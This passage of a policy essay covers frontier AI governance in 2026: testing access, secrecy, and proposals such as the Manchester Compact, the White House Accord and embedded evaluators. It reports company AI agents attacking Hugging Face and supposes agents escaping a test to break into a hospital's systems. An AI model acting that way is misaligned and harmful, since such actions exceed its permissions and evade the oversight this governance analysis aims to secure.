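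The case for purely voluntary access was weaker by the end of 2026 than in 2024. By then UK AISI had built up unusual expertise and goodwill, but it still lost access to an important model. The episode suggests that someone else in government needs a legal right to obtain such models for testers, and the diplomatic strength to use it, though it does not show that testers themselves should impose fines.

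### What to keep secret

Institutes have several reasons to withhold some of what they learn. Criminals could copy a published jailbreak. Thurnherr warned that even a leaked score might point rivals towards a line of research they had not considered promising. Work with intelligence agencies further limits what institutes can share. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists the handling of classified material among the questions that experts raised at a workshop on the institutes' future.

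These reasons apply to methods and detailed results. They don't justify hiding everything about a test. An institute could safely publish in most cases:

- which version of the model it tested, and when;
- whether it had a version with reduced safeguards;
- how long its staff had;
- which broad dangers they looked for;
- whether the developer had repaired the serious flaws by the time of release.

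Readers could then tell a thorough test from a brief one without learning how to repeat an attack. They could also see whether an institute had become less critical of a company over time. An agreement that lets the company block publication of even these facts would mainly protect the company's reputation.

Governments also have conflicts of interest. One part of a government may want an honest test of a model while another courts its developer for investment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, which the government estimates could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. An institute that promotes such firms might hesitate to say that one had done poor work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose giving certification to a separate body, which would reduce this risk.

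### Unequal capacity

A network also has to decide how much its smaller members should rely on the larger ones. In 2024 Japan's institute said it would not do its own research and development and planned to use other institutes' research and evaluations, although it later ran part of a joint test. Araujo and colleagues suggested that each country could specialise. For example, countries important to the chip industry, such as Japan and the Netherlands, might focus on how to govern computing power.

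Specialisation saves money and scarce staff, but it can expose every country to the same mistake. If nine countries rely on a tenth country's institute to test for biological risks, and its test understates the danger, all ten will underestimate it. Thurnherr called this a research "monoculture" and argued that several institutes should examine some results independently.

Repeating every task would be wasteful, and small institutes could not afford it. A second institute could instead repeat a random tenth of the tasks and read the transcripts. This could miss a rare error, but it would have a good chance of catching a faulty grading system. The second institute would need access to the same version of the model, so even this check would require the developer's permission before a release.

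Araujo and colleagues also described a network with several levels of membership, in which core members would see the most information and accept more limits on their own activities. Developers might trust a small core more easily. But the countries outside it would mostly be those that already have the least access, and they would have to take the core's conclusions on faith.

Larger institutes can narrow the gap by sharing their skills. Around the start of December 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening UK AISI's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Training and software would help a small institute test public models and scrutinize results from other institutes. But UK AISI cannot pass on its early access to American models.

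## What stronger arrangements are now proposed?

The most prominent official plan is the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 (19 countries, the EU and the African Union) to sign in November 2027. Other proposals range from independent evaluators inside American companies to a new UN institution. By early December 2026, none of these proposals had given anyone a new legal power over a frontier developer. Six American companies had signed a White House Accord, but it is voluntary, and the Compact did not yet have a text.

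| Proposal and status | Who would be bound | Who would check | What would follow a breach | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manchester Compact** (announced) | G20 governments that sign; developers only through national law | "Independent experts", not yet named | Nothing specified | The UK |
| **White House Accord** (signed, September 2026) | Six American companies, by their own promise | Outside auditors and a committee of each company's board | No legal penalty | The Trump administration and the six companies |
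| **Embedded evaluators** (pledged) | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Outsiders with access like an employee's | A report by the evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel** (agreed, September 2026) | The two governments, which agreed only to talk | Nobody | Nothing specified | The US and China |
| **UN institution for frontier AI** (joint appeal) | States that agree to create it | The institution | Undecided | 22 political leaders and the UN Secretary-General |
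| **Ban on superintelligent AI** (campaign) | All developers | Undecided | Undecided | Campaigners and a few politicians |

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and seek shared global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). On 30 November he named the Compact before the Liaison Committee, senior MPs who question the prime minister. The leaders' summit in Manchester is due on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

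His office listed four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Openness:** developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

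Much of this is already in the G7's Hiroshima Code, which asks developers for outside testing and incident reports. Burnham adds an emphasis on human control and a plan to seek the signatures of the American and Chinese leaders, whose countries both belong to the G20.

The guardrails are still so general that it would be hard to tell whether a developer had broken one. Burnham wants developers to be "quick to report incidents", but he did not say how quickly or to whom. California already requires them to report within 15 days in most cases. If G20 leaders agreed on a deadline and named an authority to receive the reports, they would go further than the G7 has.

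G20 agreements are political promises, so developers would have new legal duties only where governments wrote the guardrails into law. Britain has not done this for frontier models. Stuart Harvey, who runs the company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. That would give the government some leverage without waiting for the G20.

### The institute's letter and the missing standards

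Burnham based his warning on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), sent by UK AISI's two directors and dated 29 November. It mainly concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

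The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes these passages, along with a warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* reports that the directors also knew of no method that guarantees that a model always behaves as its developer intends.

The letter deserves attention because UK AISI tests models before their release and sees more than most outsiders. Of its two main claims, the one about how safety techniques fail is stronger, because testers can observe those failures directly. The other, a forecast about self-improvement, depends on how much of their own research companies manage to automate, which nobody outside those companies can measure well.

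Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit. His office promised that the UK's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami later in December 2026. None had appeared by 4 December. On 2 December the institute published a primer, *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), which introduces ways of telling what an AI system is doing.

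The standards will probably be voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It wanted to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It also observed that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. Standards for that stage would be useful, since most existing tests take place shortly before release.

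### Who backs the British plan?

Support from other governments is hard to find so far. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in an interview on 3 December that Britain and India could "lead the way" on standards, according to ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. He called the British guardrails consistent with India's own focus, but his remarks express a British hope and do not commit India.

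Companies have been friendly but have promised little. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia went to Buckingham Palace, where King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI.

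These ten principles include a demand that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Another assigns developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". But the principles are not meant to shape regulation, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes, and attending a reception does not commit a company to anything.

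### Auditors for American companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. They promised to evaluate their models internally, hire independent external auditors and have their boards oversee the work, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Donald Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but a company that dismissed its auditor would not be breaking the law.

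The Accord's main strength is its list of signatories. Meta and xAI had published no Hiroshima report and did not sign the Paris Declaration in November, but both accepted outside audits when the US president asked them to.

How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures without the auditor testing a model. If the procedure requires one day of tests for dangerous biological knowledge, a company that spends one day on them passes, even if a proper test would take a month. The Accord will reveal little about the models unless auditors can also judge whether the procedures are good enough.

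The administration may yet propose something firmer, such as a duty to report security breaches. Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has until about the beginning of February 2027, 120 days from early October, to make recommendations. The White House could also extend the work or pass it to another body.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's, so that the evaluators could verify safety practices and report incidents of AI misbehaviour, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow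 frontier development* (2026).

Such evaluators could see things that UK AISI usually cannot. With an employee's access, they might watch a training run, read the safety team's warnings and notice if managers ignored them. In July 2026 OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator might not have realised sooner, but could have told outsiders what the company knew and when.

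An evaluator paid by the company will be under pressure to be tactful, as any auditor would be. The contract needs to give the evaluator permission in advance to publish serious findings, or the company can keep them private. A right to stay for a fixed term would also help, because the company could not end the arrangement after the first unwelcome report.

In a second essay in November, Amodei called for legislation as well as promises, International Business Times UK reported. His principles for that legislation included risk assessments, testing, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

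He and Altman also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press. The Council, unlike the General Assembly, can impose binding duties on every UN member. The briefing gave the two executives' request a prominent audience but did little to bring a binding rule closer, because a briefing creates no duties and the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions.

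### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel to communicate about AI concerns on 20 September, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping later that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two countries were to hold their next exchange by November.

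A channel of this kind could help in a crisis. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack. If American officials can quickly explain what happened and how to stop the agents, China is less likely to retaliate.

But neither side promised to make its developers test their models or contain their agents better.

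### A UN institution or an outright ban

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the joint appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. Twenty other leaders also signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Britain, France, Japan, India, the United States and China were absent at the launch.

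The signatories made three requests, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

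The last idea needs several things that do not yet exist. If, for example, a threshold applied to models that can take over a well-defended company network without help, governments would first have to agree on a test for that ability. Someone with access to unreleased models would have to run the test and be free to report the result. The states would then meet, but the leaders did not say whether the states could order the company to stop. Hindustan Times notes that the appeal neither creates an agency nor defines the thresholds.

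Campaigners wanted more than world leaders' calls for coordination. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). His colleague Mark Brakel demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026). The leaders did not explicitly propose a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

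Others want red lines, meaning things no developer may do, whatever the benefit. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, more than 200 public figures urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an opinion article in the British political magazine The House, goes further and calls for a ban on the grounds that even the creators of the most advanced systems may be unable to control them reliably.

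A ban on superintelligence would be hard to draft. Researchers use the term for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, but no test marks the point at which a model becomes one. The term is also now ambiguous in the United States, where Trump ordered federal agencies in September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, his order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. Negotiators would need to define the banned systems by what they can do.

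### Could anyone check?

Recursive self-improvement is especially hard to police because it happens inside a company. Outsiders can test a model that is for sale, but they cannot see who decided how to train it.

If governments agreed that a person must approve every major step in building a new model, an inspector checking compliance would need records of each decision and some assurance that the company had not left any out. The inspector would also have to look for hidden projects by comparing the company's use of computing power with the training it had declared. Even then, a company could obey the rule without people being in control, because an employee might approve hundreds of an AI system's suggestions a day without understanding them.

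An embedded evaluator could look into all this but would also see the company's most valuable secrets, which makes the evaluator's nationality a problem. When the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it also cut off the company's own foreign employees. A British evaluator working at Anthropic would presumably have lost access too, and China is unlikely to let American inspectors into its laboratories.

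Each country could instead appoint evaluators for its own developers and share only their conclusions, such as whether they had found an undeclared training run. This would protect most secrets. But China would have to trust evaluators working with American companies, and the United States would have to trust evaluators working under the Chinese government.

The proposed arrangements would also need enough staff. CAISI is the obvious American candidate for this work, but its annual budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

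### A weak deal with everyone, or a stronger one without them

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the think tank Chatham House, gives the British plan conditional support, arguing that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. The G20 offers a way to include them, but it works by consensus, so one reluctant government can weaken the text for everyone. The likely result is a text like the New Delhi Declaration, which both powers endorsed and which never uses the word "safety".

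Burnham's government has also talked of a "coalition of the willing", according to The National. A smaller group could agree on deadlines and outside testing without American or Chinese consent, then apply the rules to any company that wanted to sell in its members' markets. If the 22 leaders behind the September appeal joined Britain, those markets would be large enough for most developers to care about. The rules would still not cover models that a company used only at home.

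*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed three possible groups for institutes to work in: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, those countries plus China, or a forum open to all countries. Britain could use more than one of these. A coalition could draft detailed standards while the G20 agreed on a shorter text about incidents and human control.

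Trump has rejected global control of AI, so the United States looks more likely to sign a text that relies on national checks. American companies have already accepted outside auditors in the Accord, and two have offered embedded evaluators. If the Compact required each government to have independent experts check its own developers, American officials could present this as something they were already doing. Washington would still be in charge of the checks on American companies, but it would have made a commitment to other countries, whereas the Accord is only between companies and one president.

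### The case against new international rules

One objection is that governments cannot write good standards yet. UK AISI's directors doubt that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. Treaties are slow to amend, so if states required those techniques by treaty, companies might spend years complying with methods researchers had already abandoned.

This is a good argument against prescribing particular safeguards, but a much weaker one against a duty to report break-ins or let outsiders test a model, since neither depends on knowing which safeguards work. Governments could also keep technical details in a separate standard that experts update.

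Other critics object to a single global authority. Nik Kairinos, who runs the company RAIDS AI, told TechRadar that more international oversight is "absolutely necessary", but that AI is developing too quickly in too many countries for one organisation to police. He preferred a wide range of AI companies scrutinising one another. TechRadar replied that many of those companies share a financial interest in moving fast. Rivals also have a motive to exaggerate each other's failures as well as expose them, so somebody independent would still have to judge the evidence.

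Even effective rules could do harm. Besides burdening small companies, expensive tests might lead developers to withhold models from poorer countries if releasing them there was not worth the cost of compliance. The September signatories recognised that the gap between richer and poorer countries could widen, and asked for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, but did not say who would pay for it.

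The most difficult objection is that rival powers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that secretly continued developing AI would gain on those that slowed down. Only better verification can answer this objection, and it does not yet exist for AI. Until it does, governments can more safely sign agreements on reporting and testing than an agreement to stop.
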